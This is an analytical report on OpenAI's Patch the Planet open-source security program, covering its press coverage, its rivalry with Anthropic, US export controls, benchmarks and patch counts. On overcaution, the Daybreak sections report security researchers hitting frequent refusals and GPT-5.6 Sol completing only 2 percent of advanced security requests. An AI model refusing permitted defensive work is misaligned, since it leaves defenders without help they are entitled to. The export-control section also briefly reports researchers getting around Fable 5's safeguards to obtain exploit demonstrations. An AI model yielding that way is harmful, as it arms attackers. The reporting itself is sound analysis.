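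Parts of Ropek's report also appeared elsewhere. In France, Soumillon (2026), in *OpenAI lance Patch the Planet pour sécuriser l'open source*, compared the engineers to emergency responders, then discussed log4j and Mythos. The Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad put the reference to *Hackers* near the top of *"OpenAI" تطلق مبادرة لحماية البرمجيات مفتوحة المصدر من الثغرات الأمنية* (2026). TechWorldBD's *OpenAI advances AI-powered bug detection, expands security efforts* (2026), from Bangladesh, used a photograph credited to TechCrunch. A shared film reference or photograph is much weaker evidence of borrowing than the long run of matching points in Sizov's and IT Home's versions.

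Not all the foreign coverage is based on Ropek's report. The Greek repost of WIRED's article on hashmag.gr is apparently a machine translation. In its headline, OpenAI "continues the myth of Anthropic" instead of taking on Anthropic's Mythos, which makes OpenAI sound like a follower rather than a challenger.

The headlines and summaries of two other reports stayed close to the announcement and suggested no motive for OpenAI. They were Webrazzi's *OpenAI'dan açık kaynak projelerdeki hataların tespit edilmesini ve düzeltilmesini sağlayan girişim* (2026), from Turkey, and ICTjournal's *OpenAI mobilise l'IA pour corriger les failles open source* (2026), from Switzerland. A journalist shares the ICTjournal byline with "NetzKI Bot". KI is the German abbreviation for AI, so the publisher presumably used an AI tool to help write the piece.

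### Who repeated the judgment of motive

Five of these reports share enough with Ropek's to show what each writer kept.

| Point in TechCrunch's report | Begeek | Sizov | IT Home | Antipov | Windows Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name alludes to *Hackers* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| log4j as the example | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mythos and the fear of exploits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
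| OpenAI turns the formula around | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Doubts about the program's future | Duration and scale | Duration and scale | Duration and scale | Scale | Scale |
| Competitive swipe at Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Servan, Sizov and IT Home repeated the judgment about Anthropic, while Antipov and Windows Report dropped it. All five kept some version of the doubt about the program's future, and Windows Report expanded on it, complaining that OpenAI had not explained how it would choose projects or how many maintainers could take part. None of the five reported figures from the first week or named a participating project.

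The three who repeated Ropek's judgment changed its strength. Sizov's word for the swipe, "удар" (a blow), is harsher than the English, and Servan's "petite pique" is gentler. Sizov, like Ropek, gave his own impression, that it is hard not to take the launch as a blow at Anthropic. IT Home made the most important change by presenting that impression as a general view. It wrote that the move would inevitably "be seen as" competition with Anthropic, without saying by whom.

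IT Home also removed a qualification from the passage on Mythos. Sizov wrote that much of the worry about such tools "seems" to come from their ability to find bugs and create exploits. In its Chinese version, IT Home stated as fact that most of the industry's concern comes from this ability.

By late June, journalists in four countries, writing for TechCrunch, Begeek, InternetUA and IT Home, had made the same point about OpenAI's motives. If three of them took the idea from the fourth, their agreement adds little support, because they could all be repeating the same mistake. None of the three added an interview, a document or an argument about timing that might have tested Ropek's reading. Servan's version deserves slightly more weight than the other two because he rewrote the material and chose to keep the point, so he presumably agreed with it, though his agreement tells us little about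 OpenAI.

The two omissions are not evidence against the reading either. Antipov and Windows Report did not dispute that OpenAI was competing with Anthropic. They may have thought the remark too speculative for a news report, or cut it for length. Leaving it out was defensible, since Ropek had offered an opinion and they had nothing to check it against. But as a result, Antipov's article presented Mythos as a source of danger without indicating that its maker was OpenAI's competitor in the same field.

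Engadget and WIRED are more useful as second opinions. Both connected OpenAI's security work with Anthropic's, but they worded it differently from Ropek and show no sign of having used his report.

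## Rivalry with Anthropic as a motive

Reporters who linked Patch the Planet to Anthropic made two separate claims. Engadget wrote that OpenAI had created Daybreak in response to Anthropic's Glasswing. SiliconANGLE and Techzine saw an opportunity for OpenAI, which made its June announcements while the US government was keeping Anthropic's best models off the market. The dates are consistent with a response to Glasswing. OpenAI may have timed the launch to exploit Anthropic's absence, but the dates rule out that it devised Patch the Planet for that purpose.

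### From Glasswing to Patch the Planet

In the timeline below, the dates of Anthropic's June models come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The dates of the two companies' first steps toward selling shares come from Fortune (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026).

| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| February | Starts Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot for invited defenders | |
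| March | Releases a preview of Codex Security | |
| April 7 | | Announces Mythos Preview and Glasswing |
| May 11 | Launches Daybreak | |
| June 1 | | Discloses that it is moving toward a listing |
| June 2 | | Extends Glasswing to about 150 more organizations |
| June 8 | Discloses a confidential draft of its listing papers | |
| June 9 | | Releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | | Suspends both models after the government's order |
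| June 22 | Launches Patch the Planet and the full GPT-5.5-Cyber | |
| June 26 | | Gets permission to restore Mythos 5 for selected US organizations |
| July 1 | | Restores access to both models |

OpenAI was already working with defenders before Glasswing existed. Its February pilot let invited organizations use GPT-5.3-Codex for defensive work, according to The Week's *OpenAI plans rival to Anthropic's 'dangerous' new AI model 'Mythos'* (2026). That article, published two days after the Glasswing announcement, cited an Axios report that OpenAI would soon release a new cybersecurity model in stages, much as Anthropic was doing. The Week called this a bid to compete with Mythos, but also said that OpenAI had nearly finished the model, so the work must have begun before Anthropic's announcement. Glasswing may have influenced the staged release, but OpenAI had already limited access in its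 February pilot.

The case that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic is stronger for Daybreak. Engadget called it "clearly the company's competitor" to Glasswing in May, and three of the partners it listed, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were also Glasswing launch partners. The two companies were therefore courting some of the same customers, who could work with both. The trade publication IDM wrote in *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* that Glasswing had promised "an almost identical outcome". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a different reason on X, writing that AI was "about to get super good at cybersecurity" and that OpenAI wanted to help companies secure themselves.

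The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic was already familiar before the June 22 launch. On June 2, the research firm Gartner held a session for security executives called *OpenAI Daybreak vs. Anthropic Mythos* (2026). Stories that presented the launch as a contest may reflect this habit of comparing the two companies as well as anything OpenAI did that day.

The best evidence about Patch the Planet itself is the release date of an update to the Python library aiohttp. The update, which fixed flaws Trail of Bits had reported, came out on June 7, two days before Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and five days before the government acted against them. Trail of Bits must have found the flaws even earlier, so OpenAI could not have designed the program to fill a gap that nobody yet knew would open.

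### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export license for something the general rules may not cover. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented. According to a Bloomberg report reposted by NewsTimes (2026), Anthropic needed a license before transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That included foreigners in the United States, even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

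Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out that the government did not publish the order. According to Anthropic, officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could use one of them.

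Anthropic said that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the government had restricted Anthropic over a capability that a competitor's product also had. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Neither account gives OpenAI any part in the decision.

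The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26, another letter from Lutnick allowed a limited return of Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), published by the German broadcaster DW, reports that Lutnick said the department could reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments, which included reporting malicious activity and working with the government on protocols for future models.

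Anthropic later replaced both models, releasing Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

OpenAI was therefore launching its strongest security model on June 22 while that model's closest rival was unavailable. The advantage was brief, since some American organizations could use Mythos 5 again within four days and the general public could use Fable 5 again within nine. OpenAI could not have known how long the gap would last, but Patch the Planet, which depends on weeks of engineers' visits and further rounds of projects, would have been a slow way to exploit it. The release of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which approved defenders could start using at once, fits that motive better. OpenAI also continued Patch the Planet after Anthropic's models returned, with later work on PHP.

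### What the CyberGym scores compare

WIRED supported its picture of a contest with results from CyberGym, on which GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8. CyberGym contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, according to Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*. Each task works as follows:

1. The AI agent receives a project's code from before a vulnerability was fixed, and a short description that usually gives the flaw's rough location, type and cause.
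2. The agent writes an input meant to trigger the flaw. It can run the program, see what happens and try again.
3. The graders run the final input on the old version and on the repaired one. The agent succeeds only if the old version crashes and the repaired version does not.

Reproducing a known vulnerability from a public report is hard. Wang and colleagues cited earlier research in which human experts needed about five hours to do it. In their own 2025 tests, the best combinations of agent and model succeeded about 20 percent of the time. Scores above 80 percent a year later show very fast progress at both companies.

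However, the test covers a narrow part of security. Its vulnerabilities came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, and are mostly memory errors in C and C++ programs. The aiohttp flaw that could expose a value computed from a password is a different kind of mistake and would not crash a program. In the main version of the test, the agent is also told in advance that a vulnerability exists and roughly where it is.

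If both companies ran all 1,507 tasks, the difference of 1.8 percentage points comes to about 27 vulnerabilities. VibeCodeHQ (2026), a blog, shows 83.8 percent for Mythos 5 in a chart from Anthropic's launch, while OpenAI reported the 85.6 percent from its own testing. Differences in setup can change a score by far more than 1.8 points. When Wang and colleagues turned on GPT-5's "thinking" mode, which lets the model reason at length before answering, its score rose from 7.7 to 22.0 percent. Without a test of both models under the same conditions, the figures are weak evidence that OpenAI's model was better.

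They are somewhat better evidence that OpenAI was competing. OpenAI did not mention Mythos 5, but it claimed "new state-of-the-art performance on CyberGym", which implies a comparison with other companies' models. Anthropic had used the same test in April to show how far Mythos Preview was ahead of its earlier models, so readers who followed the field would have known to compare OpenAI's result with Anthropic's.

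In June, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem et al., 2026) introduced a benchmark for discovering, reproducing and patching vulnerabilities. It has 920 vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects, and several of its developers had worked on the original CyberGym. Comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on the patching tasks would bear more directly on Patch the Planet's work.

### The race to list

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their first steps toward selling shares to the public on June 1 and June 8, respectively. Both companies therefore had a reason to impress investors, who would be comparing them. Axios described a race to raise tens of billions of dollars. Fortune called it a "precarious moment" for OpenAI, because ChatGPT appeared to be losing its early lead. Patch the Planet, announced two weeks later, could have helped OpenAI show that it was keeping up in security, where Anthropic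 had received much of the attention.

But when OpenAI disclosed the draft, it said that it had not decided on timing and that a listing "may be a while". By June 29, a week after Patch the Planet launched, the company was reportedly considering a delay until 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) put the listing in the first half of 2027. Publicity in June would have been of limited use for a share sale a year later, though OpenAI still had to persuade private investors to fund it in the meantime.

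The companies' prospectuses, which describe their business and its risks to investors, don't settle whether rivalry with Anthropic was a motive. OpenAI submitted its draft confidentially, so the public could not see whether it presented Daybreak as an advantage over Anthropic. Anthropic's prospectus became public in October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed ten main points from it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), mostly about finances, control of the company and AI risk, and none concerned Daybreak. Even if Anthropic had named Daybreak as a competitor, its view of the program would not have shown why OpenAI started it.

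OpenAI's later statements make the commercial rivalry clearer without linking it to Patch the Planet. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in early November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said most of its revenue came from business customers, a market where it competed with Anthropic. OpenAI also turned Daybreak into a line of models, including Daybreak Red for authorized attack testing. In promoting it, the company used its own earlier work as the point of comparison, saying that GPT-5.6 Sol had completed a simulated 32-step attack in seven of ten attempts, against two of ten for GPT-5.5.

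Anthropic went public first. It began trading on Nasdaq in November after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The 18 days without its best models evidently did it no lasting harm with investors.

### Trust in Washington

Techzine described OpenAI as "unburdened by the dispute" between Anthropic and the US government, but did not claim that OpenAI had launched the program to please officials. One could argue that OpenAI had this motive because an AI company has to persuade governments to let it release models that could help attackers, and visible work for defenders makes the company easier to trust.

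OpenAI's announcement gives this idea some support. The company wrote that it had discussed "today's announcements" and its preparations for "upcoming model releases" with the US government. It mentioned its work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models before release, and with two White House offices implementing a new executive order. Under the order, developers could voluntarily let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. OpenAI also said that in the previous month it had arranged access to its security models for six countries and European Union institutions. It was about to release GPT-5.6, so it had an immediate reason to want officials' confidence.

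Fortune's Tristan Bove made a related argument in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), writing that open hostility with the Trump administration could stand in the way of Anthropic's IPO, as could the risk that officials would switch off its models again. Anthropic later listed the Pentagon, with which it had fallen out over surveillance and autonomous weapons, among the risks in its prospectus, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. The same reasoning would give OpenAI a financial interest in good relations with Washington. But Bove was writing about cooperation with the government in general, and he did not argue that free security work would secure good relations.

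Anthropic's experience is a reason to doubt that Patch the Planet would spare OpenAI from government restrictions. Anthropic had been running Glasswing for two months, and discussing Mythos with officials for at least as long, when the government restricted its models anyway. In the week Patch the Planet launched, OpenAI also had to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," Altman wrote on X that Friday. OpenAI may still have hoped to win officials over, but the program brought it no visible exemption.

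Defensive work did matter in a more limited way. When the Commerce Department began to relent, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies before allowing Fable 5 back on general sale. An AI company that already works with defenders may therefore be able to keep a restricted model in use while officials argue about a wider release. This is a good reason to run programs like Glasswing or Trusted Access for Cyber, which give vetted organizations access to a model, but a weaker reason to send engineers to volunteer projects.

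### Other explanations for the timing

The flood of AI-found vulnerabilities gave OpenAI and Anthropic each a reason to help defenders, whatever the other was doing, which may be why they started similar programs within weeks of each other. In April, Anthropic predicted that the ability to find vulnerabilities would soon spread to other developers, and it invited "other AI industry members to join us in helping to set the standards". OpenAI did not join Glasswing, but by starting its own defensive program it did part of what Anthropic had asked for.

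Inferring imitation from the order of events can be misleading, as Anthropic's later conduct shows. In October it announced a program with three levels of access for security professionals, five months after OpenAI launched Daybreak, which also had three. Anthropic may have borrowed the three levels, but not the basic idea of vetting people before giving them more permissive models, because it had said in April, before Daybreak launched, that a "Cyber Verification Program" was on its way.

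Rivalry could also have worked alongside a real wish to help. After seeing the attention Glasswing received, OpenAI may have looked for a problem Anthropic had not solved and settled on the shortage of people to write and check fixes. Maintainers would get the same patches either way, but the motive would be more likely to affect how long the help lasts, since a company that mainly wants to match a competitor has less reason to continue once the competitor moves on.

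The dates show that OpenAI had the opportunity to respond to Glasswing. It had eleven weeks between the Glasswing announcement and the launch of Patch the Planet, and its closest competitor was at a disadvantage on launch day. The dates don't establish OpenAI's motive, because they are also consistent with a program meant mainly to help overworked maintainers. It would help to know when OpenAI first approached Trail of Bits, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include that date. An approach before April 7 would make it hard to call the program a response to Glasswing, while a later one would leave that explanation open without proving it.

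## Customers, product use and goodwill as motives

OpenAI's commercial interest in Patch the Planet is easier to examine than its rivalry with Anthropic because the company published what it gives maintainers and what it sells to everyone else. Under the program's terms, projects get OpenAI's products free for a limited time. OpenAI also openly uses the program's results to promote Daybreak. It is reasonable to infer that the company hoped to win over developers as well. There is little evidence that it wanted to use the work as training data.

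### What a project receives

According to OpenAI and Trail of Bits, a selected project gets:

- a week of one Trail of Bits engineer's time
- patches for the flaws the engineer finds, and help with the project's security tools
- six months of ChatGPT Pro, a personal subscription that includes Codex
- access to Codex Security, if OpenAI approves it
- API credits, which pay for using OpenAI's models from the project's own software

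OpenAI had been offering maintainers the subscription, the scanner and the credits since March. The Decoder's *OpenAI offers open-source maintainers six months of free ChatGPT Pro* reported that developers who preferred other coding tools, such as OpenCode or Cline, could apply too. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Codex for Open Source*, put the price of ChatGPT Pro at $200 a month, so six months is worth $1,200 per person. He also pointed out that Anthropic had announced six free months of its own $200 plan eight days before OpenAI announced its offer.

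Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Open Source Fund*, called the March offer "an explicit counter to Anthropic's developer-outreach strategy". He put the API credits at up to $25,000 per project, from a $1 million fund. The fund could cover only 40 projects at the maximum amount.

Patch the Planet therefore added the engineers and their patches to an existing package. This counts against the simplest commercial explanation, that OpenAI wanted maintainers to try Codex. The March offer already served that purpose without OpenAI having to pay a security firm.

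### What the engineers leave behind

A free period can still create paying customers if people start to depend on the product before it ends. For a maintainer who got ChatGPT Pro at the June launch, the six free months end in late December 2026. By then the project may use Codex to review changes or sort bug reports, and its maintainers would have to pay, find another tool or do the work by hand again.

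The consultancy twimbit made this argument about the credits OpenAI gives to startups, writing in *OpenAI is now funding startups with a currency it prints itself* that each token a startup uses "pulls the default a little further toward OpenAI". Applying this to maintainers is an inference, and the comparison is imperfect because a volunteer project, unlike a successful startup, usually won't have money for the bills.

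Much of the engineers' work needs no AI model, so projects depend on OpenAI less than they would if the work ran only on its models. The fuzzing setups are ordinary programs that a project can keep running after the engineers leave. At python.org the engineers installed zizmor, an open-source tool that checks the scripts a project uses to test and publish its code. The added tests and written threat models, which describe the attacks a project tries to resist, also require no AI model.

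The engineers also recommend a plain-text file called AGENTS.md, which tells an AI agent which of the project's documents to read. Trail of Bits recommended it for AI-based security research in general, so a maintainer could presumably use the same instructions with a rival's agent.

The automated searches are more closely tied to OpenAI. Trail of Bits built its search for variants of old vulnerabilities around Codex's "/goal" feature, and later published prompts for using it. OpenAI said projects could use the free subscription and credits to run Trail of Bits' workflows for deduplication, triage and patching. Another company's agent could probably do these jobs if someone rewrote the prompts and tested the results, but a busy maintainer has little reason to do that while the existing setup works and is free.

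The terms therefore create a convenient default, and nothing in them obliges a project to stay with OpenAI.

### The products on sale

OpenAI updated its Codex Security plugin on the day it launched Patch the Planet. Developers can use the plugin to scan a whole codebase or a single change, trace how an attacker might reach a flaw, and work through a backlog of reports from other scanners or bug bounties. It can export results to other companies' security tools in standard formats, so customers can keep the tools they have.

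The Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which opened the same day, lets security companies build OpenAI's models into what they sell. A partner such as CrowdStrike or IBM uses the GPT-5.5 version for verified defenders, and its customers benefit without getting direct access to the model. OpenAI showed the logos of 28 firms. These companies already have contracts with the large organizations that OpenAI wants to reach, so they also give OpenAI a sales channel.

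On August 10, OpenAI introduced two levels of access:

- Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer blocks on security work. OpenAI recommends it for most of them.
- Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security, for jobs such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable. It launched with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much the levels differ. In an internal test, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent of advanced security requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed 2 percent. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported these figures correctly, but added that customers can't use GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for weak points in production systems. SiliconANGLE seems to have misread the announcement. OpenAI gave that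 task as an example of what GPT-5.6 Sol refuses, and said it had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less.

Both levels, Blue and Red, are commercial products. In September, OpenAI offered Blue to verified US government bodies at half the "standard commercial pricing" and Red at full price. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), a post about the partner program, ends by directing organizations to their security provider or to OpenAI's sales team.

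### Where the sales would come from

OpenAI could earn very little from the maintainers themselves. Trail of Bits has listed 72 codebases under review. If five people on each paid $200 a month after the free period, OpenAI would collect $864,000 a year, compared with the $17 million it says it has committed to open-source security.

Large companies are a much bigger market. Soon after Daybreak launched in May, the research firm Forrester estimated in *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* that a Fortune 500 company would budget between $250,000 and more than $2 million for each major body of code, on top of what it already spent on other vendors' tools. By that estimate, nine contracts at $2 million or 68 at $250,000 would bring in as much revenue as OpenAI had committed to open source. The numbers are rough because Forrester made its forecast before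 OpenAI had published prices for its security models. Even so, a sales motive seems to make sense only if Patch the Planet attracts companies beyond the projects it helps.

Patch the Planet could attract customers by demonstrating what OpenAI's models can do. A bank that relies on Python might learn that OpenAI's model had found flaws in it that others had missed in years of review, and ask for a scan of its own code. Trail of Bits' report on zlib, which has GPT-5.5-Cyber in its title, is useful to OpenAI in the same way.

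OpenAI's Daybreak page lists Patch the Planet, Codex Security and the company's security models as parts of one defense system. The page also shows how many codebases are under review and how many patches have been accepted, and it invites companies to become Daybreak partners or work with one. OpenAI therefore uses the program in its marketing, but this doesn't show that it started the program for that purpose, since a company would naturally advertise good results whatever its original reason.

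### The sums, and why credits are not cash

The sums that OpenAI and others have announced take different forms, which makes them hard to compare.

| Commitment | Who pays | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Open Source Fund | OpenAI | $1 million | API credits |
| Grants through the Linux Foundation | AWS, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | $12.5 million together | Money |
| Project Glasswing credits | Anthropic | Up to $100 million | Credits for using its models |
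| Project Glasswing donations | Anthropic | $4 million | Money |
| Codex Security preview | OpenAI | 20 trillion tokens | Subsidized scanning of private and open-source code |
| Open-source security under Daybreak | OpenAI | $17 million | API credits and direct support |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | OpenAI | $1 billion over six months | Subsidized access, training and technical support |

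The $17 million is the closest figure for Patch the Planet, but it also covers other work. OpenAI says it includes credits and direct support for work with Trail of Bits, Calif and a group it calls "Linux Arkrites", and with maintainers more widely. The company hasn't published how much of this is money. Its page gave the same figure when the program covered 41 codebases and later, when it covered 65.

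OpenAI pays Trail of Bits an undisclosed fee and, WIRED reported, gives it unmetered use of its models. Forrester's account of the May launch listed Trail of Bits among Daybreak's partners, so Trail of Bits had a business relationship with OpenAI before Patch the Planet began. These ties give Trail of Bits an interest in the program's reputation as well as in the projects, though they don't make its findings wrong.

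Credits are worth less to maintainers than money because maintainers can spend them only on OpenAI's models. They can't use them to pay a developer, which is what Stenberg had asked for at curl. Credits also usually cost OpenAI less than their face value, since it sets its own prices and pays only to run the models. Unused credits cost it almost nothing. But when capacity is short, credits can cost OpenAI revenue, because subsidized scans take up computers that could serve paying customers.

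At GPT-5.5's list prices, the 20 trillion tokens would cost between $100 million and $600 million. Forrester gave those prices as $5 per million tokens, or pieces of text, that the model reads and $30 per million that it writes. The total would probably be nearer $100 million, because a scanner reads far more than it writes.

Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, so its $100 million in credits would buy at most 4 trillion tokens. OpenAI's subsidy is five times that many tokens, but may be worth about the same in dollars. It is unclear which company gave up more, because neither has said what its tokens cost to produce.

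Anthropic gave its $4 million in cash. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* says $2.5 million of it went to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which fund and coordinate security work on open-source projects, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic also contributed to the joint $12.5 million grant. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said its own share was $2.5 million but didn't give the others'. OpenAI may have put more money into open source than Anthropic's $4 million if its $17 million is largely engineers' fees, but it may not have if the sum is largely credits.

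### The $1 billion offer

On September 3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters about a much larger commitment, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidized access, "targeting it to be consumed over the next six months", or by about early March 2027. Water systems, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can apply.

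Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* described the $1 billion as "credit against OpenAI's own products". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* gave the clearest statement of a sales motive, noting that the offer lowers the cost of defense and also "installs OpenAI's models" in the systems behind water treatment and regional banking. It added that OpenAI had given no list price, so nobody could tell how large the discount was.

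The Next Web was writing about the September offer, and its argument fits that offer better than it fits Patch the Planet. Utilities and banks have budgets, however tight, and may keep paying for a tool once their staff have learned it. The outlet's main practical objection, that a rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers", also applies less to Patch the Planet, which sends someone to do the work.

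Open-source maintainers are not guaranteed a share of OpenAI's $1 billion commitment. The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* reported that OpenAI had not defined which independent projects qualify. According to OpenAI's application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, applying does not guarantee funding or access to a model.

### Goodwill among developers

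OpenAI had reason to want maintainers' goodwill. AI tools had flooded maintainers with reports, and some had begun to refuse AI-written work. AWS wrote that some projects had set rules for AI submissions and others had stopped accepting outside contributions entirely, to prevent a flood of AI-generated pull requests. Codex, the coding agent OpenAI sells, is less useful to a developer whose changes a project won't consider. A maintainer who has received good AI-assisted patches may be more willing to accept others. No commentator made this argument about Patch the Planet, though Guido came close when he spoke to WIRED about the benefits of AI coding tools.

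Vaughan attributed a similar aim to OpenAI in March, writing that its free package positioned the company "as a partner to the open-source ecosystem". The package included most of what maintainers now get through Patch the Planet, so his comment applies reasonably well to the later program.

Goodwill could also help with customers. Forrester had complained in May that Daybreak was "more focused on the commercial realities" than on responsible disclosure, in "stark contrast" to Glasswing. Six weeks later OpenAI had a program with volunteer maintainers, coordinated disclosure and free patches. This gave Daybreak the public-interest side that Forrester had found lacking, though OpenAI may not have planned it as an answer to such criticism, since Trail of Bits was already at work by early June.

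Commentators suspected Anthropic, too, of seeking publicity. On the day Glasswing launched, Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz". But he thought the caution was probably justified, and hoped OpenAI would take part. By the same reasoning, Patch the Planet can be worth doing even if good publicity gives OpenAI a motive for it.

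OpenAI's wish for goodwill also gives it a selfish reason to pay for the human review that maintainers need. Maintainers would resent wrong reports or careless patches, especially from a company that had promised to relieve them of both.

### Experience and training data

OpenAI may have wanted the large amount of data the program produces. When Trail of Bits' engineers reject a false finding or lower an exaggerated severity rating, they create an example of a model's mistake with an expert's correction. Such examples could help OpenAI train a better model. The code and the merged patches are already public, but the rejected findings, the engineers' reasons and the private discussions with maintainers mostly are not.

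No published term shows that OpenAI trains on this material. Neither OpenAI's launch post nor Trail of Bits' program page mentions training data, and the contract between the companies is private. In 2025, OpenAI's general policy was to train on conversations in personal ChatGPT plans, including Pro, unless the user opted out, but not on API data unless the customer opted in. If the same policy applies here, OpenAI could train on a maintainer's conversations under the free subscription, but by default not on work paid for with API credits. Trail of Bits may have negotiated different terms for its engineers. A project that handles unpublished vulnerabilities should ask which terms apply before it accepts the subscription.

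There is better evidence that OpenAI learns from practical experience, which doesn't require training on anyone's data. It said the June version of the Codex Security plugin drew on lessons from "internal and customer usage". In August it said GPT-5.6-Cyber addressed feedback from security researchers who kept running into refusals. The new model completed 95 percent of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, up from 57.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI didn't name the researchers, but Trail of Bits' engineers had been using the earlier model full time.

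Another change in August matches the firm's experience even more closely, because its engineers had corrected many exaggerated severity ratings. OpenAI described an internal test in which models search open-source code for new flaws and lose marks for rating their severity wrongly, and said it had aimed GPT-5.6-Cyber at this skill. OpenAI didn't credit Patch the Planet, and it could have learned of the problem elsewhere, since exaggerated severity was a common complaint about AI-written reports. Still, a large group of expert users, working on real projects and in regular contact with OpenAI, plausibly helped it decide what to improve.

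### Whether self-interest keeps the help going

One reply to all these suspicions is that maintainers should prefer a helper who gains something. When money is short, a company has more reason to continue a project that brings in customers or improves its products than a charitable one.

Alpha-Omega is some evidence for this. Google, Microsoft and AWS have backed it for years, and its grants have paid for full-time security engineers at open-source projects. AWS, whose interest has lasted at least four years, gave a self-interested reason for contributing when it called secure open-source projects "the foundation on which we deliver the cloud services" its customers use.

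But AWS benefits whenever the code it runs becomes safer, whoever fixes it and with whatever tool. OpenAI also depends on open-source software and shares that interest. Its sales interest is narrower, because it gains most when the fixes demonstrate its own models on projects that customers have heard of. The first participants included curl, Python and Go, which fits that interest, although anyone trying to protect the most users would have chosen them too. A better sign of OpenAI's motives would be whether it keeps paying for engineers at projects few customers know, once Daybreak sells well without the publicity.

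## What maintainers said and what had been fixed by November 2026

By early November 2026, maintainers had accepted 472 patches from Patch the Planet, and those whose comments Trail of Bits published praised it highly. Daniel Stenberg of curl gave a less enthusiastic account on his own mailing list of a visit that turned up one confirmed vulnerability. The program had also found about three times as many issues as it had patched, even though it was meant to relieve maintainers who already had too many bugs to fix.

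### The running count

Trail of Bits keeps a running count on its program page, which listed 2,055 issues in 72 codebases on November 5. Maintainers had accepted patches for 472 of the issues, and patches for another 207 were still open. The remaining 1,376 issues had no patch yet. About 23 percent of the issues had an accepted fix, and maintainers had accepted about 70 percent of the patches written.

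OpenAI's Daybreak page showed lower totals on November 1, probably because the two companies update their pages at different times. The figures OpenAI published in August let readers see how the work developed.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, November 1 | Trail of Bits, November 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebases | 41 | 65 | 72 |
| Issues | 858 | 1,885 | 2,055 |
| Patches written | 263 | 661 | 679 |
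| Patches accepted | 143 | 458 | 472 |
| Issues without a patch | 595 | 1,224 | 1,376 |
| Accepted patches as a share of issues | 17% | 24% | 23% |
| Accepted patches as a share of patches written | 54% | 69% | 70% |

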